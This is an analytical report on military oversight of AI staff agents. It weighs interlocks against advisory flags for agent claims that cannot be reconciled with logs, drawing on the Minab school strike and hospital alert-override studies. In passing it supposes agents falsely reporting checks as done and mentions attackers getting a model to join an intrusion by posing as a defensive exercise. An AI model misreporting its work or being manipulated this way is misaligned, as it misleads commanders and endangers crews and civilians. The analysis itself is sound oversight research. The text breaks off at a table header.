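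The last premise carries most of the weight. It is also weaker than it looks, because the gate doesn't know that the claim is false. Let p be the probability that firing now would hit a helicopter, L the harm if it did, and W the harm done by waiting. Holding is the better choice only if

W < p × L.

The premise is only that W is smaller than L. If p were 37%, the share of unreconciled claims that were false in the earlier example, waiting would be justified only if it did less than 37% as much harm as hitting the helicopter. The true threshold is even lower, because a unit that never acknowledged may have no aircraft in the block.

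### Oktenli's case for stopping by default

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher on autonomous systems, has argued for something close to a fail-closed interlock in military systems. In a June 2026 essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, he worries that an autonomous system can finish an action before anyone has time to review it, leaving the commander to answer for a decision she never made. He adds that a series of steps that each look harmless can cause serious harm, and that an attacker can trick a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse to do. His example is an intrusion into about thirty organizations, disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers got a model to take part by presenting the work as an authorized defensive exercise.

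Oktenli would therefore have a mechanism outside the model check authority at the point of action, preferably one anchored in hardware that the system doesn't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrived. He calls this designing it to "fail toward inaction". Low-stakes actions, such as moving a sensor, could go ahead without a human. He doesn't want to slow every system to human speed, which he thinks would give the enemy an advantage.

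In his August essay for the Modern War Institute, he proposes a rule for removing and restoring a weapon's permissions: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Under this rule, a weapon whose navigation fails should immediately lose permission to attack, and a single good position fix shouldn't restore it. He would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if, for example, the target track changes before the weapon fires. To the objection that an enemy could then disarm a weapon by jamming it, he replies that the enemy is jamming already and that giving a weapon full authority on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A jammed weapon could still navigate, track a target or relay data.

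These essays are about whether a system is authorized to act. They don't discuss agents that report unfinished work as done, so applying them to status claims is an inference. A later piece by Oktenli, *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (2026), opens with a brigade staff hearing that a supply route may be impassable. That is closer to staff work, but the title is still about authorization.

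The August essay supports the inference better than the June one. In it, Oktenli wants developers to define what must be true before a system may take each kind of action, and "every unit has acknowledged the closure" would fit naturally on such a list. But a missing record differs from a missing authorization. A strike that nobody has authorized is unauthorized by definition, whereas crews may have acknowledged a closure even when the log doesn't show it, as they had in 63% of such cases in the earlier example. Stopping for lack of authority enforces the commander's decision. In the artillery case she has already approved the mission, so a gate that checked only her authority would let the guns fire, and stopping them for lack of a record might override her.

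Oktenli also appeals to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. As he summarizes it, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its set limits should end the engagement or ask its operator before continuing. This is a precedent for stopping by default, but a staff agent that sends messages about airspace is probably not a weapon system under the directive. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

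### When waiting is safe

The premise that waiting does less harm is easiest to accept for a strike that can wait a day. Planning for daily air sorties has long followed a 72-hour timeline, according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study of AI in military planning. Suppose that, the day before a raid on an ammunition depot, an agent reports that it has checked the target against the list of protected sites, but the list's system has no record of the check. Holding the plan for an hour while someone repeats the check does almost no harm, so W is close to zero. The hold is right even if only one such claim in several hundred is false, so the staff doesn't need a good estimate of p.

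But waiting is no longer a safe state once the bombers are in the air and other aircraft have planned their missions around the raid. Another hour's delay could then wreck the plan or leave crews exposed, so it is harder to decide what to do about the same missing record than it was the day before.

In self-defense there may be no time to wait. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force, but it exempts time-critical defenses. The paper explains that Trophy, which protects armored vehicles, defeats an incoming rocket within milliseconds, and that other systems shoot down mortar shells within seconds of detecting them. A gate could read a log in that time, but if the record it needed were missing, the hold would last until after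 the shell landed and have the same effect as a decision not to defend the base.

Defenders can do some of the checking earlier. Before the crew switches such a system to automatic, a gate could require a record that friendly aircraft have left the area it covers. If no shells are in the air, the crew can usually wait safely for that record. If an attack began during the wait, waiting would no longer be safe, and the crew would need a way to switch the system on without the record.

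The artillery case falls between the raid and the mortar shell. The four minutes available are enough to radio the helicopter unit, but there is no safe state because the infantry is under fire the whole time. Whether holding or firing is worse depends on where the helicopters are and how close the enemy's shells are landing. Neither is in the message log, so the premise can't justify a rule that always holds fire.

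The staff also can't settle the matter by sorting weapons by whether they can wait, because that depends on the mission. Earlier the same morning, the same guns may have had a mission to crater an empty road before nightfall, and a missing acknowledgement could have delayed it for an hour without hurting anyone.

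## Advisory flags and the argument for leaving the decision to staff

### How an advisory flag works

An advisory flag can be a grey icon that few people notice or a message that fills the duty officer's screen. Its designers have to decide what it shows, who sees it, when it appears and whether anyone must acknowledge it.

A flag with only the word "unverified" gives staff little to work with. In the artillery case, a better one would name the helicopter unit, give the time the closure order went out, and state that the software had read the log and found no reply. The officer who coordinates artillery fire would then know which unit to call. If the software couldn't read the log at all, the flag should state that.

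The flag is most useful to the fires officer, who can both find out more and stop the guns. The gun crew can stop firing but doesn't know where the helicopters are, and the commander may be busy with another part of the battle. Sending the flag to everyone isn't necessarily safer, since each person may assume someone else is dealing with it.

An early flag leaves more time to act. If the software raises one as soon as an acknowledgement is two minutes late, the officer may still reach the unit by radio, but she will also see many flags for replies that are about to arrive. A flag raised just as the guns are due to fire would be wrong less often, but by then she could only let them fire or stop them.

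The software can also ask her to acknowledge the flag with a click or type a reason for going ahead. If the guns fire on schedule whether or not she responds, the flag is still advisory, and her click only records that she saw it. If the guns wait for her click, the flag is an interlock with an easy override.

### The argument for a flag

The case for an advisory flag also has four premises:

1. Staff know things that are not in the records.
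2. Records are often missing for innocent reasons.
3. The commander is responsible for the decision, so it should be hers.
4. The cost of waiting varies too much from case to case for a rule written in advance.

If all four are true, the software should point out the gap and let the staff decide what to do about it.

The first premise is often true. The fires officer may have heard the crews acknowledge by voice radio, or she may know that their helicopters are in a hangar for repairs. People can also foresee dangers that no sensor has detected. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in a command post at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Radar had not detected it, and about 20 minutes earlier a loudspeaker had announced the all clear, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A gate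 that opened whenever radar showed no threats would also have let the soldiers leave their bunkers. Many of the wounded said commanders had heard warnings that the building was particularly vulnerable to drones, but the Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect its soldiers.

But an interlock with an override also lets the officer use what she knows. If she heard the acknowledgement, she can release the guns in a few seconds. The two designs give different results only when she does nothing, and with the flag, the guns then fire without anyone having used her knowledge. Her knowledge may also come from the agent. If she believes the crews acknowledged because she read the agent's summary ten minutes ago, she is only repeating the claim the software couldn't confirm.

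A flag has an advantage when holds come faster than staff can release them. In the earlier example, 121 of every 1,000 claims were unreconciled. If a headquarters' agents made 1,000 claims a day and an action was waiting on each claim, staff would have about five holds an hour to deal with. Under jamming, with 425 unreconciled claims, they would have almost 18.

Innocent gaps in the records are also common, at least in the earlier figures, where 63% of unreconciled claims were true. But an officer can think of an innocent explanation just as easily when the claim is false. "They probably answered by radio" sounds plausible whether the crews acknowledged the order or never received it, so its plausibility shouldn't reassure her, though a call to the unit might.

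The number of gaps in the log that have innocent explanations depends partly on how the headquarters keeps its records. If radio operators typed each voice acknowledgement into the log, an interlock would cause fewer false halts, and the argument for a flag would be somewhat weaker. But operators in a division under attack may not have time to type.

The premise about responsibility appeals to fairness, because a commander answers for what her guns do and it seems wrong to hold her to account for a choice that software made. But she can also decide in advance. Commanders already draw no-fire areas on the map, which their artillery may not fire into unless the headquarters that drew the area gives permission or troops have to defend themselves. A commander who orders a no-fire area still makes the decision herself, and the same would be true if she ordered an interlock.

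In the artillery case, it isn't clear which rule respects her decision. She approved the fire mission on the understanding that the staff would close the airspace first. If the closure has failed, firing on schedule carries out her order under conditions she never approved. A flag leaves the decision with her only if it reaches her, or someone who can speak for her, while the decision can still be changed.

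The best reason to use an advisory flag is that the harm from waiting varies, and nobody writing a rule months earlier can know whether the guns will be shelling an empty road or protecting infantry under fire.

Still, this favors staff judgment only if the staff judge well. Suppose that holding is the better choice in a share q of flagged cases, that staff choose correctly in a share a of them, and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. A rule that always holds is right in q of the cases, and a rule that never holds is right in 1 − q. Staff judgment beats both rules only if

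a > max(q, 1 − q).

If holding is right in half the cases, staff only have to be right more than half the time. If holding is right nine times in ten, they have to be right more than nine times in ten, which is difficult for an officer with four minutes to decide. The formula is a rough guide, because one kind of mistake is usually much worse than the other. Still, it suggests that discretion is most valuable where cases differ and staff have time to tell them apart.

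The argument also depends on staff reading the warning and thinking about it. Experiments on ignored warnings give some reason to doubt that they will. If staff dismiss every flag, the guns will fire on the basis of every unreconciled claim, just as they would with no check.

### What the law requires

DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, could be read as favoring flags. The 2023 text requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over ...". An interlock can stop a commander from acting on her judgment, so one could argue that the directive forbids interlocks.

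That would misread the requirement, which is meant to prevent force that no human has judged. A hold on the guns isn't a use of force. A flag doesn't automatically satisfy the requirement either. If the guns fire before anyone reads the warning, the only human judgment behind the shot is the commander's earlier approval. That approval may well be enough, since the directive doesn't define "appropriate", but the flag has added no human judgment to it.

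The directive may not apply to the artillery case. The staff agent is probably not a weapon system, and the directive also excludes unguided munitions, which would include ordinary artillery shells.

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a US missile strike on an Iranian school, explains the main rules. Most come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard the relevant provisions as binding custom.

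The people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on their time and resources, but Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. They must take constant care to spare civilians, both in planning the attack and in carrying it out. If they doubt whether a normally civilian place, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

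In the US view, an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believes that a target is lawful has met the obligation, because commanders can act only on the information they have at the time. Any dispute is then about whether the belief was reasonable.

These rules protect civilians from attack but not soldiers from their own side's shells, so they don't determine whether the guns should wait for the helicopter unit. The commander's duties to the unit's crews come from military orders, safety rules and her own country's law.

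The rules do matter when the unconfirmed report is about civilians. In the planned raid on the ammunition depot, no record confirms the agent's claim to have checked the list of protected sites. The planners have a duty to verify the target, and the agent's statement that it checked the list is not verification. Repeating the check takes an hour and the raid is a day away, so it's feasible, and the law very probably requires it. Once the bombers are minutes from the depot, less may be feasible. But however little time remains, the attackers still need a reasonable basis for believing that the depot is military.

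The presumption of civilian status applies to the depot, not to the agent's report. A missing record is not evidence that the depot is a school. If planners have recent photographs of ammunition trucks driving in and out, they can still reasonably treat it as military. But if the agent's check was their only recent evidence, they may be unable to rebut the presumption. Since a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

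The duty to suspend an attack has a higher threshold, because the error has to become apparent. A missing record doesn't make an error apparent, though a contradicting record might, for example if the protected list showed a clinic at the depot's coordinates.

These rules don't settle whether a developer should build an interlock or a flag. A commander who has only a flag can comply with the law by reading it and having someone repeat the check, while an interlock doesn't prevent her from breaking the law by releasing the hold without thinking. A flag does change her legal position, because once she has seen a warning, she will find it harder to argue that acting on the report was reasonable.

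### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while classes were in session. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026). President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

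The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*) that US Central Command, which ran the operation, nevertheless drew up the strike coordinates from outdated information.

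On July 7, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the targeting system. Three people familiar with the decisions said the warnings identified intelligence on possible targets as years old and in need of rechecking. Two of them said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's follow-up for CNN later that month, repeated their account. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

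A senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before staff could add it to the strike list, according to Antena 3 CNN's detailed Romanian version of the July 7 report. In the terms used here, that makes the warning an interlock with an override rather than a purely advisory flag. If the account is accurate, the Minab strike is at least as much evidence against a block that a hurried senior officer can lift as it is against a flag.

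Analysts had been rushing to update the records of thousands of targets before the war. They began with the ones they expected US forces to strike first, mostly mobile targets and those that seemed most dangerous to American forces, and got through most of them. Fixed sites had a lower priority because they don't move. As a result, intelligence on many targets on the strike list was more than ten years old when the bombing began, Antena 3 reports.

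An analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but logged the remark in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. The Los Angeles Times carried that reporting in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators cited reports, which they qualified with "if accurate", that reviewers had looked at the site several more times in later years without anyone updating the database.

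Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. They said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also said nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error.

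Nearly all of this comes from people who spoke anonymously, and it could change once the inquiry is public. A US official told Cohen that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years and involving several layers of possible missteps. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of early December, there was no sign of its release.

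### Why the warnings didn't work

According to CNN, the warnings reached people with the authority to act on them in time to keep the site off the list. But their content was weaker, because they were about the age of a record and many records were old. An officer who sees the same message on target after target learns very little about any one of them. The analyst's remark that this site had changed would have been much harder to dismiss, but it was in the wrong system. A warning that a unit has not acknowledged a closure is more specific than one about old data, though it would be much less effective if half the units on the list had one.

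Pressure from above also seems to have mattered. CNN's sources said senior Pentagon leaders pushed for targets quickly, and one said Central Command's own leadership didn't push back. An officer under that pressure has a strong reason to approve the next site and no reward for putting it on hold, and better wording on the screen would not have changed those incentives.

Another danger is that people who count on a warning may check less carefully when none appears. If the staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence did this, their belief in a flag that didn't exist did harm. A headquarters that installs reconciliation software runs the same risk with claims the software marks as confirmed and with any problem it was not built to find.

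After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. As that person described them, they flag problems but don't block action. They should help if the main failure was that nobody in the targeting process knew about the school. They would help less if the main failure was commanders' willingness to bypass warnings, although a specific warning ("children's play markings visible since 2018") is probably harder to bypass than a general one. This report has no test of that.

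A stricter interlock might have prevented the strike by requiring an analyst to look at a current image of any fixed site with an old record before anyone could add it to the list. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the schoolyard, so an analyst who looked would probably have noticed them. But if the interlock had required only a recent review, one of the later reviews mentioned in the senators' letter might have satisfied it, even though the database entry was still wrong.

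The legal judgments on the strike are based on the same failure to check. In *Iran* (2026), a statement from less than two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Department of Defense declined to comment on their report.

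Just Security also found a violation of the duty to take precautions but doubted that the strike met the threshold for a war crime, which requires intent and knowledge. It considered a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic. Its analysis, published before CNN's July report, noted that a case for command responsibility would be weak without evidence that commanders had received a specific warning of the misclassification. The warnings CNN described were to recheck old data and did not identify the building as a school. They make it harder to argue that it was reasonable to believe the building was a military target, but they don't show that anyone knew this belief was false.

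### How far the comparison goes

The database at Minab contained an old entry that had once been correct, and anyone could see its age. As far as is publicly known, nobody there relied on an agent's false report, which would have been wrong from the start and could have looked recent. The strike is therefore evidence of how commanders treat warnings under pressure, but it provides almost no evidence of how often agents are wrong or how well software would catch their errors.

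An agent could make this kind of failure worse. Suppose staff assign an agent to recheck old target records, and the software removes each warning once the agent reports that it has looked at a current image. A false report would remove the warning, and the senior officer would see a record with today's date and no warning. To prevent this, the software should remove a warning only when the imagery system's log shows that someone opened the image, and preferably only after an analyst has also recorded what it shows.

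The comparison also depends on the share of targets that had warnings, which is not public. Suppose, for illustration, that the first day's strike list has 1,000 targets, 5 of which are really civilian sites, and that all 5 have warnings about old data. If 50 targets have warnings, 1 in 10 of those is a civilian site, and a block would hold up only 5% of the list. If 700 have warnings, only about 1 in 140 is a civilian site, and a block would hold up 70% of the list.

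Even then, a block could be right if waiting does less harm than p × L, the probability of a disaster times the harm it would do. If a mistaken strike kills 150 people, p × L is 15 deaths per target if there are 50 warnings in total, and about 1 death per target if there are 700. For many fixed buildings, a day's delay would presumably do less harm than that, because the building will still be there the next day.

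But each delay does more harm when many targets are held at once. Planners wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, and holding 700 targets would have given those forces time to shoot back. Holding 50 would hardly have been noticeable. CNN reported only that many of the targets had old intelligence behind them, which is compatible with either figure.

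## Overrides: what people do with stops and warnings

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on what busy professionals do when software flags a problem with an order. When a doctor prescribes a drug by computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an unsafe dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. The doctor can close some of these warnings with a click, while others block the order.

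### What an override rate measures

The *override rate* is the share of warnings or holds that people override. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 hospital studies and found average rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The usual explanation is *warning fatigue*, which hospitals call alert fatigue. People who see many warnings respond less and less to all of them, including the important ones.

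But a doctor who overrides a warning may be right. In the earlier example, 63% of unreconciled claims were true, so a fires officer who judged every claim correctly would override 63% of her flags. Under jamming she would override 89%, not much less than the 100% overridden by an officer who dismissed every flag without reading it.

Many of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors judge whether each override was appropriate. The share they approved ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and two of the studies show how misleading the override rate can be. Doctors in intensive care overrode 93% of warnings about doses, and reviewers approved 88.8% of those overrides. Doctors treating outpatients overrode 78.2% of warnings to adjust a dose for a patient's kidney function, but reviewers approved only 29.4%. The share of all warnings that doctors wrongly overrode was therefore

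intensive care: 0.93 × (1 − 0.888) ≈ 10%
outpatients: 0.782 × (1 − 0.294) ≈ 55%.

The outpatient doctors had the lower override rate but more than five times as many inappropriate overrides per warning. Five of the studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

A headquarters could do a similar audit after an exercise, when the organizers know which of the agents' claims were true. If staff overrode flags on false claims as often as flags on true ones, the flags did not help them tell true claims from false ones.

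### Blocks and warnings in hospitals

Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a block or a control group. The block applied when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause severe bleeding. In this report's terms, it was an interlock with an awkward override. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, a blocked clinician could proceed by entering that the order was to prevent a type of pneumonia or by phoning the pharmacist.

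The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of alerts in the blocked group (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148).

Accounts differ on what the control group received. A summary on a federal patient-safety website calls it "a less stringent warning", which would make the trial a direct comparison of an interlock and a flag. But Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, describes it as the existing pharmacist intervention. The registry entry, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, likewise describes a pharmacist recommending that the clinician stop the combination. The trial therefore shows that a block worked better than a pharmacist's phone call, though the ten-minute limit may have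 understated the calls' effect if some came after it.

The hospitals' ethics board at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so clearly better that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. Six months after the trial began, the board ended it early. The block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine says none of them was harmed, but Strom spoke of harm in his interview with HealthExec.

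If the blocked group had responded like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have ended as desired instead of 111. So the block produced about 85 extra desired responses and four serious delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which a trial of this size could hardly show. Some patients do need both drugs. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both, including some with HIV. A rule based only on the drug pair can't identify the patients who need both.

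Making people answer a warning could avoid the delays of a block, but it may not improve their decisions. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a companion trial with 1,963 clinicians, which compared a warning that clinicians had to answer with an ordinary passive one. Both warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the warnings that required an answer and 28% of the passive ones, a difference well within chance. The block was tested on different drugs, so its 57.2% isn't directly comparable with the 25%. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that making the fires officer click on a flag would improve her decision.

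The Cleveland Clinic blocked orders for laboratory tests that a doctor had already ordered that day, and doctors could lift the block only by telephone. *Reducing duplicate testing* (Procop, Keating and colleagues, 2015) found the block 92.3% effective, against 42.6% for an alert that doctors could bypass on screen. According to *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014), the main campus used the block and regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice, used the alert, so the clinic doesn't seem to have assigned the two at random.

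Doctors at the main campus had ignored an earlier soft alert. When the block replaced it, they insisted on a way to override it. They could do this by phoning the laboratory, where staff recorded the doctor's name, the test and the reason, but they did so for only 3% of their orders. In an abstract, Procop and his colleagues (2014) counted 11,790 blocked tests in two years and no reports of ill effects.

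This block probably caused less trouble than the one in Philadelphia because a repeat blood test is rarely urgent, and because the screen also showed the doctor the latest result. A commander whose guns are on hold has no similar substitute for firing. The phone call also deterred doctors because it took effort, which can discourage justified overrides as well as careless ones. Under fire, an officer who knows the airspace is clear might not have time to go through the procedure.

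Blocks worked better than softer warnings in three of the four comparisons reviewed in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues. Eleven studies reported side effects, including delayed care and clinicians who avoided the blocked part of the software. The equivalent in a headquarters would be an officer who passes the firing order by voice radio because the software keeps holding it.

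A flag can also work well if it appears before people have made up their minds. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, describe software that put a red outline around the checkbox of any test already ordered during the visit. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for imaging, and clinicians had no alerts to dismiss. This was a before-and-after study rather than a randomized trial, and it found no drop in duplicate drug orders, which were rare to begin with. In the artillery case, the equivalent would be to show the missing acknowledgement while the commander is deciding whether to approve the mission, rather than four minutes before the guns fire, when she has already decided.

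Doctors are also more likely to dismiss a warning when they are busy. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched staff on three heart wards in London. The staff overrode 80% of 56 alerts during ward rounds and 51% of 63 at other times. On a ward round, a senior doctor usually made the decisions and a junior colleague typed them in, so the person deciding often didn't see the warning.

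One of the London doctors admitted forgetting to press the override button for one drug in a large batch. The software held the order, and nobody noticed until a colleague asked why the patient's potassium had not been prescribed. A gate on the guns could fail the same way if the staff assumed a mission was going ahead while the software was holding it.

### False alarms and misplaced trust

People respond less to alarms after many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* describes an experiment in which 138 students did a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The students tended to respond to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true.

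Suppose the fires officer does the same and can't tell which flags are more likely to be on false claims. In the earlier example, 45 of the 121 flags, or 37%, were on false claims. She follows up 37% of the flags, which is also 45, and finds about 17 of the false claims, missing 28. Under jamming there are 425 flags, of which 11% are on false claims. She again follows up about 45 flags, but finds only 5 false claims and misses 40. A real officer would do better if the flags gave enough information for her to choose which ones to follow up.

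The effect also appears outside the laboratory. According to UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), people become less likely over time to act on warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms. In other laboratory experiments, the effect was much smaller when people could check whether an alarm was valid, even if checking took effort, though a heavy workload from other tasks influenced the result. A specific flag would make checking easier, provided the officer has time to call.

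People can also rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency called *automation bias*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong guidance, as when the guns fire because an agent wrongly reported the airspace closed. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software gave no alert, as when the fires officer doesn't call a unit because no flag appeared.

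More accurate software can make both errors more likely. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more such errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Staff have little reason to check reports from an agent that is right 95% of the time, or to check the few false claims that reconciliation confirms. The same officer could ignore a flag because most flags are false alarms and later trust a report because it has no flag.

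Over-reliance can also stop colleagues from catching each other's mistakes. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* describes an experiment with flight crews who received wrong automated cues. They followed those cues more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less with one another before deciding.

### Experiments with military personnel

Two recent experiments suggest that soldiers may be less inclined to defer to AI than many people fear. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from a partly hidden image. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets did so in 14% of cases, compared with 23% for a group of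 702 young people from the general public surveyed in 2022.

That gap may reflect differences in skill more than in trust in AI. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Both groups changed their answers most often when the advice came from an algorithm described as extensively tested, so the label influenced the cadets too. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how an officer would respond to her hundredth flag of the day.

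The other experiment used a replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two rounds of tests. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians were at risk. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

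Reluctance to trust a machine, known as *algorithm aversion*, could help or hurt in the artillery case. An officer who distrusts the agent's report may phone the helicopter unit without prompting. But she may also distrust the software that flags the report. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

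The Israeli participants no longer preferred human sources when they received more detailed information. This is encouraging if the detail comes from execution records but worrying if it comes from the agent, because a false report that lists every unit and the time of its supposed acknowledgement may be more convincing than a vague one.

### From the ward to the headquarters

None of these experiments tested how officers respond to a flag or a hold on an agent's false report. The hospital results most likely to apply to officers are those that depend on ordinary limits of attention. A fires officer who gets dozens of flags a day will probably stop reading some of them, and requiring an extra click probably won't change that. Pressure should make the problem worse, as it seems to have done on the London ward rounds and, if CNN's account is right, among the commanders who bypassed warnings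 before the Minab strike.

The blocks' success rates are much less likely to carry over. The doctors in Philadelphia and Cleveland could phone a pharmacist or a laboratory, but the helicopter unit may be unreachable for the same reason its acknowledgement is missing. An enemy may also cause false alarms on purpose to gain an advantage, a problem doctors don't face.

Mistakes can also do more harm in military action than in medicine. A doctor's bad override usually endangers one patient, but a commander's can kill a helicopter crew or a school full of children, and a false halt may also cost many lives. Four delayed treatments were enough to end the Philadelphia trial, and the hospitals learned of them because the ethics board had asked for monitoring. A headquarters that counted only the bad strikes its interlock prevented would miss comparable harm from false halts.

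## The cost of delay

### When a hold costs time

A headquarters that wants to count the harm from false halts first has to know how long each one delays the action. This is often less than the time the check takes, because the action may not be due yet. If *slack* is the time between the start of the check and the moment the action is due, then

delay = max(0, check time − slack).

The guns in the artillery case are due to fire in four minutes. If the fires officer gets an answer from the helicopter unit in 90 seconds, they fire on schedule and the hold causes no delay. If the answer takes ten minutes, they fire six minutes late. Starting the check two minutes earlier would cut that delay to four minutes. The crews can also load and aim while she is on the radio, so the hold should apply only to the firing.

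Average check times understate the delay. Suppose calls like this one take one minute half the time and seven minutes the other half. The average is four minutes, the same as the slack, but holding still delays fire by a minute and a half on average, because the guns fire three minutes late after a slow call and don't fire early after a quick one.

Shelling also does more harm in some minutes than in others. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, explains that the first 45 to 60 seconds of shelling usually drive infantry into cover. Russian gunners therefore try to deliver most of their shells in the first five or six minutes, after which each gun slows to between one and three rounds a minute. If the enemy battery works this way, the worst of the shelling may be over before the division's guns could fire. The main harm from further delay might then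 be that the battery escapes and shells others later.

### The threshold for holding

A hold is worthwhile, as the argument for interlocks showed, only if the harm from waiting, W, is less than the expected harm from acting, p × L. For an unreconciled claim, p is the probability that the claim is false, and L is the average loss from acting on a false one. Dividing by L gives the threshold for holding:

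p > W / L.

L is an average because a false claim often does no harm. If hitting a helicopter counts as a loss of 400, and a unit that never acknowledged has a helicopter in the block a quarter of the time, L is 100.

If L is 100 and W is 20, the threshold is 20%. In the earlier examples, 37% of unreconciled claims were false in normal conditions and 11% under jamming, so the staff should hold in the first case and proceed in the second. If jamming also makes agents' claims false more often, the 11% could rise above 20%, and the staff should then hold under jamming too.

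| Conditions | Share of unreconciled claims that is false | Expected loss from acting | Loss from holding | Better choice |
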